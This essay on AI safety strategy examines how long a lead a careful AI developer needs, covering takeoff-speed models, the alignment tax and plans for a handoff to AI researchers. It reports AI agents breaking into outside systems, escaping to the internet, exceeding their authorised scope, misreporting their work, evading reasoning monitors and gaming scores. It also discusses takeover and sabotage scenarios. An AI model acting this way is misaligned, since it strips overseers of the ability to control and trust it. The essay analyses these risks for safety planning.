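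In response to the chimpanzee example, Christiano argues that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build rockets, whereas AI developers do select for usefulness, so they should find useful but limited systems before very powerful ones. Yudkowsky replies that the example still shows that a fairly small change to a brain can produce a very wide range of abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for.

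The chimpanzee example shows that such a jump is possible, but it is a single case, and evolution is very unlike engineering. Christiano can draw on many more cases. He told Filan that an industry that has spent billions on a technology has rarely overlooked some small thing that makes a huge difference. But AI may not behave like a mature industry, and he accepted that a large gain from a single idea is more plausible in machine learning than in aircraft design. He said he would become more sympathetic to Yudkowsky's view if progress came in occasional big wins, perhaps from small groups, rather than in many small, predictable steps.

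Even on Christiano's view, a single secret could greatly extend a developer's lead. He said an idea that helps as much as a computer ten times larger would be a really exceptional find. A tenfold gain is about 3.3 doublings, so if capability normally doubles once a year, a developer that found such an idea and kept it secret would gain the equivalent of about forty months of lead.

If Yudkowsky is right, the formula is of little use because there is no steady doubling time to put into it. A developer six months ahead would have a slight advantage until it crossed the threshold, then a decisive one until its rival crossed six months later. The size of the capability gap would hardly matter as long as the leader could act within those six months.

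Takeoff speed also affects whom the leader has to persuade. Scott Alexander notes in his summary of the dispute, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, that in a fast takeoff whoever has the first transformative AI controls the whole process and needn't lobby governments. The slower the takeoff, the more the outcome depends on steering governments and companies through a stream of new technology. In a slow takeoff, a six-month lead might be too small to decide anything by itself, but the careful side would have years to use other kinds of influence.

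### Davidson's models

Progress can be continuous and still very fast. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to work out how fast. He measured takeoff from the point where AI could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by economic value, to the point where it could automate all of them. "Readily" means that an organisation could profitably make the change within a year.

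His main quantity is *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computation used to train an AI with the quality of the methods. A developer can increase it in three ways, and the effects multiply:

effective compute = quality of software × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess was that the fully capable AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20% version. He then simulated how quickly developers would achieve that increase as spending rose and AI began to do some of the research on software and chips.

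The results give a rough idea of how much capability a lead of a given length would provide. The gaps and durations in the table below are Davidson's. The last two columns assume even growth over the period, although growth accelerates in his simulations.

| Version of the model | Increase in effective compute | Length of takeoff | Average doubling time | Ratio from a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
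| Best guess, humans do all the research | 10,000-fold | 12 years | 11 months | 1.5 |
| Best guess, AI helps with research | 10,000-fold | 5 years | 4.5 months | 2.5 |
| Median of many simulations | about 2,000-fold | 3 years | 3.3 months | 3.5 |

When AI helps with the research, takeoff takes less than half as long, and a six-month lead gives a considerably larger advantage. But even in the last row, a developer six months behind would have over a quarter of the leader's effective compute. That is a large disadvantage, though far smaller than the gap Yudkowsky expects.

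In a tenth of the simulations, takeoff took less than about ten months, and in another tenth it took more than twelve years. After allowing for what the model leaves out, Davidson gave a wider range, with a 10% chance that takeoff would take less than about four months and a 10% chance that it would take more than twenty years. A six-month lead would outlast a four-month takeoff but cover only a fortieth of a twenty-year one.

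The result depends heavily on the size of the gap, which Davidson could only estimate loosely from evidence about biology and machine learning. He considered anything from tenfold to a hundred-million-fold plausible. The framework also assumes that better algorithms only reduce the computation needed, so it doesn't account for one developer discovering a completely new kind of AI first. And it can't predict when an AI will become superhuman at deception or able to kill everyone. It can suggest how far apart two developers might be in effective compute, but what that difference would mean in a conflict remains a matter of judgment.

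Davidson also expected AI to far surpass human professionals less than a year after matching them at every cognitive task. He estimated that software was already doubling in efficiency about once a year, and that AI able to match professionals would increase the research effort on software more than tenfold. A careful developer with a one-year lead could then have superintelligence before its rival had human-level AI.

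That alone would not protect anyone outside the developer's offices. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson distinguished the growth of AI's abilities from the growth of its effect on the world. He guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them, but that people would take about ten years to put aligned AI to work across nearly the whole economy. Careful developers don't need to automate the whole economy to contain an unaligned AI. But if defence means changing hospitals, power grids and water systems, the ten-year figure suggests that the best AI may sit unused while those systems remain vulnerable.

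He expected much less delay inside AI companies, where regulation is lighter and the staff already know the work. So a careful developer could probably use its lead for alignment research sooner than for physical defence. Once an unaligned AI realised that it could overpower humans, it would also no longer have to wait for them to approve its use, and its effect on the world could grow very suddenly.

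One of Davidson's results is more encouraging for slow work. If full automation is equally hard in both cases, a takeoff that is two years shorter reaches full automation about three years later, because AI gives less help with research beforehand. Takeoff would then start about five years later, which would give governments more time to prepare, though without much evidence of what was coming.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, considered three feedback loops that could accelerate AI progress: AI could improve its software, design better chips, or help to build more chips. Software could improve fastest because it doesn't require new factories. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone would probably concentrate power in one country or company. If the whole chain of chip production had to expand too, many countries and industries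 would share in the growth.

The same six-month lead could therefore have quite different outcomes. In a software explosion, the leader could pull far ahead using the chips it already had. If the explosion depended on chip production, the leader would have to buy chips from suppliers who could also sell to its rivals. Davidson and colleagues thought this second kind might start more gradually but could still become very fast, so the gap might not stay small.

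How large the gap could become depends on how much software can improve before it reaches its limits. In the discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the author called his estimates of those limits especially speculative. He had interviewed people about how far efficiency could rise above that of the human brain, then asked others to review the answers. He agreed with a critic that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in his simulations, and that a wider range would make really dramatic explosions more likely. A careful developer could then gain a larger advantage if it were leading, or suffer a larger defeat if it were second.

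### Losing a lead through theft or release

All of this assumes that the rival has to develop its own AI, but it could also copy the leader's. Christiano expects the leading project to be conspicuous, such as a $500 billion effort at Google that the whole world is watching and the government regards as a key strategic asset. He told Filan that theft of its AI would probably look like other industrial espionage, in which thieves usually, though not always, stay a fair distance behind. He also expected governments to protect their AI industries, since no country wants its critical infrastructure to depend on software it can't maintain.

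Theft takes time as well, so a fast takeoff makes it harder. Spies who need six months to get into a company's network could miss a one-month takeoff entirely, but in a three-year takeoff they could fail several times and try again. But a successful theft hurts the leader more in a fast takeoff. A thief who wipes out a six-month lead closes a 1.4-fold capability gap if capability doubles every year, and a 64-fold gap if it doubles every month.

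The loss may be temporary if the thieves can run the stolen weights but can't improve on them, because the original developer begins to regain its lead as soon as it trains a better AI. But an AI that is good at AI research can help the thieves build its successor, and they can run as many copies as their chips allow. Christiano expects AIs to do most AI research late in takeoff, so a theft at that stage would also give the thieves much of the leader's capacity for AI research.

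A developer can also give its lead away. If it publishes its weights, anyone with enough chips can use them, including reckless developers, and it can't take the copies back. Publishing a method gives the lead away more slowly, because others still have to train their own AI with it. With Christiano's tenfold idea, a rival that doesn't know the idea needs ten times as many chips as the developer to keep up, but once it's published, the rival needs only as many as the developer. An employee who takes the idea to a new job could do similar damage without copying any files.

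This makes it harder to share safety research, because some methods that make AI easier to control also make it more useful. A careful developer may want every rival to have such a method, even if sharing it shrinks the developer's lead. Karnofsky's selective sharing is an attempt to spread these methods without giving up that lead, but it only works if the recipients can keep them secret too.

If the careful developer aligned its AI before it was stolen or published, the copy starts out aligned too. But the new owner can retrain it, and may remove whatever made it safe in order to make it more obedient or more powerful. The careful developer would then face an unaligned AI that began with the same abilities as its own, and would have to do any work it hadn't finished when the copy got out without a lead.

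## Subtracting what safety costs

Even without any theft, a careful developer can lose its lead by taking time for safety. This alignment tax includes both one-time and continuing delays. If the developer stops for three months to rebuild its security, its lead is three months shorter when it starts again. Testing and monitoring every new model, which a reckless rival skips, slows the developer for as long as it builds AI.

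### One-off delays and running overheads

A one-off delay of *d* months cuts a lead of *L* months to *L* − *d*. A running overhead takes nothing at first and then wears the lead away. Suppose safety work slows the careful developer by a fraction *s*. Each month the reckless developer makes a full month's progress and the careful one makes less, so a remaining lead of *r* months shrinks by *s* months. The calculation below is a simple illustration, and none of the writers discussed here proposed it:

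months until the remaining lead is gone = *r* / *s*

| Remaining lead | Safety slows the developer by 10% | By 25% | By 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 30 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 60 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 120 months | 48 months | 24 months |

The developer needs its lead only until the danger has passed. If that takes *P* months, the developer must start with a lead of at least *d* + *sP* to avoid being overtaken. With a five-month delay (*d*) and two years of danger, the minimum lead is 7.4 months if the overhead (*s*) is 10%, and 17 months if it is 50%. With either lead, the rival catches up just as the danger ends, so a developer that needs better AI than its rival's must start with a longer one.

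The speed of takeoff affects whether a percentage overhead or a one-off delay matters more. A 10% overhead uses up about three days of lead in a one-month takeoff, but 3.6 months in a three-year takeoff, which is more than an entire three-month lead. One-off delays matter more when takeoff is fast, because each month of lead then represents a larger gap in capability.

The formula treats the overhead as constant, which may overestimate the careful developer's remaining lead. Once AIs do most of the research, a developer that falls behind also has weaker researchers, so its lead could shrink faster than the table shows. On the other hand, safety work reduces the lead only if the rival skips it. Customers want an AI that follows instructions, so even a reckless developer will do the work needed for that.

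### How large the tax could be

Karnofsky's example of a low tax is 10% more effort, which one developer could easily manage. If effort translates directly into time, ten months' work takes eleven months, and a three-month lead is used up after thirty-three months. He worries about the developers who don't make the extra effort. If ten developers can build dangerous AI, and each independently has a 90% chance of making the effort, the chance that all ten do is only about 35%. A low tax helps careful developers keep their lead, but somebody still has to contain the others.

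Christiano wants to leave developers with little reason to skip safety work. He sees a tension between building the AI that works best and building one that reliably tries to do what people want, and he expects competition to push developers towards the former. They could agree to resist that pressure, or researchers could find methods that remove the trade-off. He doubts that the first developers will have much time to spare, because he expects many AIs that are almost as good to exist already. A method that halved their speed would therefore be of little use.

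His own proposal, iterated amplification, begins with a person training a weak AI. As the AI improves, the person uses several copies of it to help supervise the next round of training. The hope is that the person and the copies together always stay smarter than the AI they are training, and that each round preserves the alignment of the last. If this worked about as well as ordinary training and cost about as much, *s* would be close to zero. But by the time the method reaches superintelligence, the person contributes very little, so an error that the copies share might go unnoticed.

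Yudkowsky doubts that a developer can now make its AI safe in the time it has, because he thinks the necessary delay is longer than any likely lead. If he is right, it makes no difference whether the overhead of safety work is 10% or 50%, since the developer would run out of time either way. The dispute is largely about what researchers don't yet know, so it is hard to settle by looking at today's overhead.

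### What caution cost in 2026

Leading companies did slow some development for safety in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also found early signs that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have a critical level of hacking ability. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

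OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It had also stopped running its most advanced models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. In mid-August, many of these workloads were still waiting for more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first, so the restrictions had delayed safety research too.

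Some safety measures will keep slowing the developer down. OpenAI now monitors its models' activity whenever they use tools in training or testing, and estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the models it monitors. If all its computing carried that overhead, and its progress depended only on computing, OpenAI would move at five-sixths of its former speed, and a three-month lead over a rival that kept the old speed would disappear in eighteen months. The real slowdown from monitoring is probably smaller, since much of a developer's computing isn't used to run monitored models. But the 20% leaves out interruptions, and staff must pause an activity if they can't show within thirty minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

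OpenAI began a broader pause in September, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* dates the discovery to 20 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the pause began. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October.

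During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that popular web software uses, and that its maintainers released a fix. The money and time spent therefore gave people outside OpenAI some protection too. The pause also led to an ongoing overhead, because OpenAI's frontier models now train without live internet access and practise browsing on stored copies of web pages.

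On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorised scope and how it described its work to users. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*). OpenAI could keep developing its models during the fifty days between the two announcements, so it lost less than fifty days of progress.

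It is unclear how much the delay improved safety. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's own safety report, in which the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The blogger thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since tests become more misleading as models improve. But the report compares the new model with the last one OpenAI had released, and the model it shelved might have done worse than either.

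Anthropic, a rival developer, also paused some of its work after its agents took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that it stopped outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking ability. It also took the more disruptive step of pausing the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks while it built a new monitor. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, the date of Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, but some still awaited staff review or a better monitor. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work from early April, and that this work took priority over research where necessary.

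These figures are hard to convert into months of lead. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to twenty-five days, and it would have lost that much lead if all its progress had stopped while a rival carried on. If pauses of that length came every three months, they would be a running overhead of about 27%, and a three-month lead would last only eleven months. But both companies kept working on other things, and because both paused during the same summer, neither lost as much ground to the other as the dates suggest, though they lost more to any competitor that didn't pause.

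The pauses are even weaker evidence of how long it would take to align a far stronger system. OpenAI and Anthropic spent the time mostly on isolating their models, monitoring them and repairing security holes, all of which depends on humans still being able to notice bad behaviour and stop it. A developer with an AI that could hide its aims from every monitor would have to do different work, and nobody has done that work yet or knows how long it would take. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in remarks quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that pacing AI development means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed length of delay. On that view, delays would grow longer if the standards became harder to meet.

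There are signs that they will. In a later account of its security incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment so severe. It added that as models advance, it gets harder to monitor them and to stop them from gaming their rewards. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its new safety requirements have a lasting effect, slowing down its releases.

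### Whether AI can lower the tax

The tax could fall if AI does more of the safety work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this at Anthropic in a study published in August. They gave AI agents the job of retraining small models to remove one fault at a time. The ten faults were:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
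- obeying harmful requests disguised by a "jailbreak"
- following instructions hidden in the data a model processes
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting a flawed measure of success
- hiding uncertainty

For each fault, five agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the research literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about thirty minutes on a single powerful chip and shared the results. They could not copy a stronger model's behaviour or train on the test questions. Chen and colleagues evaluated each method on three to five tests, measuring how much it closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that made no improvement on one test scored zero overall. They also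 rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

The agents made progress on all ten faults. For every fault, their top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But the faults did not disappear, and in two of the comparison runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score.

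Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150. But the humans had one attempt and never saw any results, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150, which favours lucky scores. The study is good evidence that agents can search through many methods cheaply, but it doesn't show that they have better ideas than a person who can also run experiments.

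An early test on a much more capable model is closer to what a careful developer would need. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours retraining an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than itself. The retrained model scored 65% on an automated check for the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. If 60 hours of work by an AI could regularly replace most of that training, the alignment tax on known faults would be small. However, the unfinished model had already received some alignment training, and the check covered only the ten faults.

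Karnofsky's main fear is an AI that behaves well until nobody can stop it, and no benchmark yet reliably scores the agents' work on that problem. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues caught these attempts but note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A developer that hands its safety research to an unaligned AI might spend little and get worthless research.

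Automation also speeds up the rest of AI development, so safety work can get faster and still use up more of the lead. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because some failures appear only when a model works for days, which makes each experiment much longer. Suppose a careful developer spends nine months on capability and one on safety, so safety takes 10% of its time. If AI makes capability work five times as fast and safety work only twice as fast, capability takes 1.8 months and safety takes half a month. Safety now takes about 22% of the developer's time, and a three-month lead lasts about fourteen months instead of thirty.

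### When a company will pay

Even a developer that can bear the tax may refuse to do so if a rival is close. Anthropic wrote this condition into version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under the earlier rules, the company had committed to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its AI reached the next level of capability. That commitment did not depend on what competitors did.

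The new commitment, in an appendix on competitors, applies only if Anthropic has developed or is about to develop a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A highly capable model is roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In that case, Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, and will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

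A second commitment covers close competitors that are careful. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay until it can. If a close competitor is careless, neither commitment applies. Anthropic may still delay, but the appendix doesn't require it to.

Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one stops to improve its safeguards and the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on advanced models. That is a reasonable fear for a company with a short lead. But if every developer adopted the same rule, careful companies could stay in a close race because none of them had strong evidence about the others' precautions. Anthropic hopes companies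 will avoid this by openly demonstrating their safety measures. By July it had issued four further versions of the policy, and the latest still had an appendix on competitors.

The policy gives no number of months for a "significant" lead, and Anthropic decides whether it has one. Under this wording, the company also doesn't promise to use up its whole lead. Suppose it is nine months ahead and considers anything over three months significant. It would then delay for up to six months. If making its AI safe took eight, the commitment would lapse two months before the work was done.

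## Estimates from a few months to two years

Anthropic's policy doesn't define a significant lead in months. Others have used specific figures, mostly between a few months and two years, and have described what a careful developer should do with that time. They disagree about how likely these efforts are to succeed.

### Karnofsky's scenario

In 2022 Karnofsky described an imaginary company, Magma, which has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. (Transformative AI would change the world roughly as much as the industrial revolution did.) Magma has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable.

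Karnofsky also imagined an organisation called IAIA, which tracks AI projects and tries to stop dangerous ones. Its name was inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency. It might be a charity that companies allow to monitor them, or an agency backed by a treaty. He assumes that Magma and IAIA do what they can for humanity and trust each other, which he admits is fairly rosy.

Magma can't move too fast or wait too long, like the careful players in Karnofsky's minefield analogy. Its lead is the time it has to make its AI safe before a less careful company deploys a comparable one.

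In the first phase, Magma works on alignment, guards its AI against theft, makes deals with other companies and shares research that makes everyone safer. This phase ends once Magma can be confident that some of its AIs are very powerful and unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the second phase, it uses those AIs to counter the danger from other developers. Karnofsky hopes that customers will prefer AIs they consider safe, that this will bring careful developers more resources, and that the AIs will help build better ones. Careful developers would then keep renewing their lead, so he can assume an initial lead of less than two years and still allow for a danger that lasts longer.

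Much depends on this renewal. Suppose Magma has four months of lead left after making its AI safe. If its extra customers and help with research add a week to that lead every month, it will be nearly seven months ahead a year later. If safety work sets it back a week a month more than it gains, it will be just over one month ahead.

Karnofsky thinks the renewal might fail, and he suggests last-resort measures in case it does. IAIA could urge governments to suppress dangerous AI projects worldwide by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and credible threats of military action. Safe AIs might help by developing better surveillance or weapons. He can even imagine Magma deploying an AI with a real chance of being catastrophically unaligned, if other developers are about to deploy something worse. He wants a very high bar for that decision, since any company is likely to be biased towards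 thinking the world is better off if it acts first.

The third phase begins when unaligned AI is no longer a significant worry. People or governments might still use aligned AI to seize power, and several might try at once. Karnofsky assumes that Magma has six months or two years and works out what it should do with that time. He does not claim that either is long enough to reach the third phase.

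### Months against years

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) contrasts a lead of months with one of years. He had worked on OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, according to Aalborg University. One section of the essay is headed "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety". *AGI as National Security*, a set of notes on the essay, describes a healthy lead as one of years, meant to give a margin for safety and stability.

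He wants this margin because he thinks reliable control of AIs much smarter than humans is an unsolved problem. He thinks people can solve it, but that things could very easily go wrong during a rapid intelligence explosion. A country with a two-year lead can stop for six months when its AI starts to behave strangely and still be eighteen months ahead, while a country with a two-month lead would be overtaken during the same pause.

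Aschenbrenner, though, measures the lead of the United States and its allies over China, which isn't necessarily the lead of careful developers over reckless ones. The United States could be two years ahead of China while three American companies raced one another and spent none of that time on safety. His proposals would address part of this problem. The companies would merge, nominally by choice, into a national project, and a coalition of democracies would set up a nonproliferation system modelled on the one for nuclear weapons. He also wants much better security, because he thought in 2024 that American laboratories were practically handing their secrets to China.

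Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies must lead in AI so they can shape its rules and norms. According to RoboRhythms' *Anthropic Says 2028 Decides the US-China AI Race*, it wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in computing power by closing the loopholes through which China gets chips and copies American models. This, too, is a lead over a country, so how much it would help to contain an unaligned AI depends on how much of it American companies would give up for safety.

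A lead of a few months is enough in one of the two endings of *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. In the main story, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. In the "slowdown" ending, as summarised in TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025), the United States concentrates its computing power in OpenBrain and puts the company under outside oversight. Outside researchers join OpenBrain, which switches to AI designs whose reasoning humans can read, so that researchers can catch misalignment as it appears. They produce a superintelligence aligned with a committee of company leaders and government officials.

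By then China also has a superintelligence, which is unaligned. The American one is more capable, and the United States negotiates a deal that gives China resources in space in return for cooperation. The careful side therefore stays stronger and bargains rather than preventing the unaligned AI from being built. This works only if the alignment research succeeds within months and the weaker side prefers a deal to a fight.

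The ending shows how a short lead could be enough, but a story can't show how often it would be. The ending is also not entirely happy, since it leaves a small committee in command of the world's most powerful AI. In their introduction to an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe the two outcomes of *AI 2027* as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

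### Greenblatt's five plans

In Greenblatt's plans from October 2025, the time available for safety depends on how much governments and companies are willing to do about the risk. Several of the plans aim for a *handoff*, the point when a developer lets its AIs manage further AI development and safety work.

| Plan | Who is prepared to act | Time for safety | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
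| A | Governments, in strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and keep takeoff slow and controlled |
| B | The United States government | 1 to 3 years | Make a focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Work on alignment, then make a quick and possibly "janky" handoff |
| D | A small team inside the company | Almost none | Use a little computing power to get safety research from AIs and prepare a plausibly safe handoff |
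| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | Try to create more political will |

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. In early 2026, commenting on an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, he considered a case close to Plan C, in which Anthropic had a three-month lead. He thought the chance of a takeover would be high, perhaps around 20%, but substantially lower if Anthropic had a lead of two or three years and spent it well on safety.

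On these guesses, the risk is 55 percentage points lower with a careful company that has a three-month lead than under Plan E, and another 13 points lower with ten years of international cooperation. Because the cases differ in effort as well as time, this doesn't mean that the first three months of a lead are by far the most valuable. Hardly anyone is trying to reduce the risk under Plan E, so a company in that world could have a year's lead and gain little from it. Much of the 55-point difference may come from having a leading company that cares about reducing the risk.

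The figures are also one person's judgment, with no model behind them that others could check. They show that Greenblatt doesn't treat any lead as enough. Even a ten-year lead leaves a one-in-fourteen chance of a takeover, and he considers a three-month lead worth having although it leaves a chance of about one in five. He concluded that people should put most of their effort into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

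### Spending a lead of one to twelve months

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen worked out Plan C in more detail in a 2026 roadmap, a supplement to a scenario called *AI 2040*. The roadmap carries a warning that it is a very rough draft. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* quotes the roadmap at length and rearranges it to make it easier to follow.

The roadmap assumes that a responsible company is in the lead and that some competitor, American or foreign, will overtake it within one to twelve months. In this scenario, the company's leaders will make major sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, but they still tend to push ahead and take large risks to win.

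The company first prepares while AIs are too weak to threaten humanity directly or speed up safety work much. This phase ends when AI roughly triples the pace of the research staff's work on AI. The company then keeps improving its AIs and gets as much safety research out of them as it can, while guarding against the possibility that they are hiding their aims. It pauses when they are capable enough to take over both AI development and safety research but can't yet be trusted to do so. It spends most of its remaining lead on making them trustworthy, then hands the work over to them.

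Pausing this late means the company has to handle increasingly dangerous AIs before it stops. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some extra risk early on because better AIs get more research done in each month of the pause. If AIs made safety research three times as fast at the start of the second phase, a four-month pause there would produce a year's worth of ordinary research. If they made it ten times as fast at the threshold for a handoff, a pause of the same length would produce more than three years' worth.

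They would pause earlier if the company had an unusually large lead, since it would then have time for safety work before and after reaching the threshold. They might go past the threshold without a handoff if more capable AIs could speed up the research and the company could still keep them under control. They doubt this would help much by default, because people would still need time to understand and check the results.

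Poor security makes it hard for American companies to build up a lead, but it could also let them slow down while losing almost none of it. If Chinese companies advance mainly by obtaining American models and methods, a slowdown in the United States would slow them down too. American companies could then move at whatever pace China would manage by itself and use the extra time for safety. They might never need to stop completely.

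The company can also use its AIs to gain more time. The AIs could design better ways to check that other countries are keeping an agreement, or demonstrate the risks so clearly that governments become willing to slow down. Success would move the world from Plan C towards Plan B or A. The roadmap also includes more aggressive options, such as developing missiles and drones that could destroy a rival's data centres. It describes this as dangerous, partly because an unaligned AI might take control of the weapons.

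Some alternatives to a handoff take too long for a lead of this size. One is to copy human brains into software, so that people could think as fast as AIs and would not have to trust them. In their roadmap, Greenblatt and Larsen estimate with very low confidence that this would take three to five years for a huge, well-funded effort using powerful AI, and they call it almost hopeless under Plan C. The company could instead stop improving its AI and let itself be overtaken, put everything into safety research, and give the results to whichever company reaches the handoff first. Governments would have reason to believe its warning about the danger because it had given up its lead. But the new leader might ignore the research, and few chief executives would agree to fall behind.

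### After the handoff

The company must not spend its whole lead on the pause, because its AIs will need some time as well. They have to build more capable successors without losing the alignment they started with, and they have to deal with competitors who are close behind and may be less careful. The roadmap sketches four ways in which they could prevent an unaligned superintelligence:

- share an alignment method that works at any level of capability
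- outrun every competitor
- stop competitors through regulation
- stop competitors through sabotage

The alignment tax largely determines which of these options can work. If the tax is low enough, competitors will use the alignment method, because they don't want an AI that turns on them either. The world would then have many aligned AIs controlled by many different groups. This is the least violent of the four options and leaves nobody in sole command, but the tax must be low enough for every developer that could build a superintelligence, which is why even a 10% tax worries Karnofsky.

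If the method slows development a lot, competitors who are racing hard will not use it, and Greenblatt and Larsen think the competitors' AI will probably go rogue. The leader could try to stay ahead, but the method would slow only the leader. By the earlier calculation, *r*/*s*, a leader with one month of lead left after the handoff would stay ahead for twenty months if safety slows it by 5%, but for only two months if safety slows it by half. During that time, it would have to get through the explosive growth in software, and perhaps a second period of explosive growth in physical technology.

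Regulation could remove this disadvantage. The leader might persuade governments to require the alignment method for all advanced AI, so that no company gained by leaving it out, or to forbid every other company from building such AI, which would also give the leader a monopoly. In both cases governments would need to act within what remains of the lead, unless they had begun preparing much earlier.

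Sabotage doesn't require anyone's consent. The leader's AIs could hack other projects or plant secret loyalties in their models. In the extreme case, the company could take over the world by persuasion or with its own army. Plan C would then be a pivotal act, and Christiano's and Critch's objections would apply in full. A company that starts out hoping to share its methods could still end up doing this if the tax were high and governments were slow.

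Greenblatt and Larsen write that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover", because the resources it assumes are too small for a high degree of safety. This sounds gloomier than Greenblatt's 20% for a three-month lead. It isn't clear that the two statements are consistent, although the most likely of several outcomes can have a probability well below half, and Larsen may be more pessimistic than Greenblatt.

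They also expect companies to do worse than the plan. They guess that companies will improve their AIs too quickly and will hand off too late because people will want to stay involved after they can no longer follow what is happening. The AIs would end up in charge without anyone having decided that they were ready.

### Getting ten years by agreement

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, which recommends a way to get much more time. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", rather than the single year it might otherwise take. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, a commenter from the project confirmed that the alignment roadmap assumes much less lead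 time than this.

Kokotajlo explained why he wants such a long lead in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox published. He thinks a few months are probably not enough to align a superintelligence, and that it will probably take more than a year. Since an unaligned AI could hide its faults, developers can't rely on finding and fixing each one. They may have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence and redo some training with a different design. Safety measures will also take time or computing power at every stage.

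He isn't sure that even a decade would be enough, and thinks it probably wouldn't be if humans did all the research. But he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AIs, each as good as a human researcher and thinking a hundred times as fast, could solve the problem in a few years. So his estimate depends more on how soon people can get AI researchers they can trust than on the number of years available.

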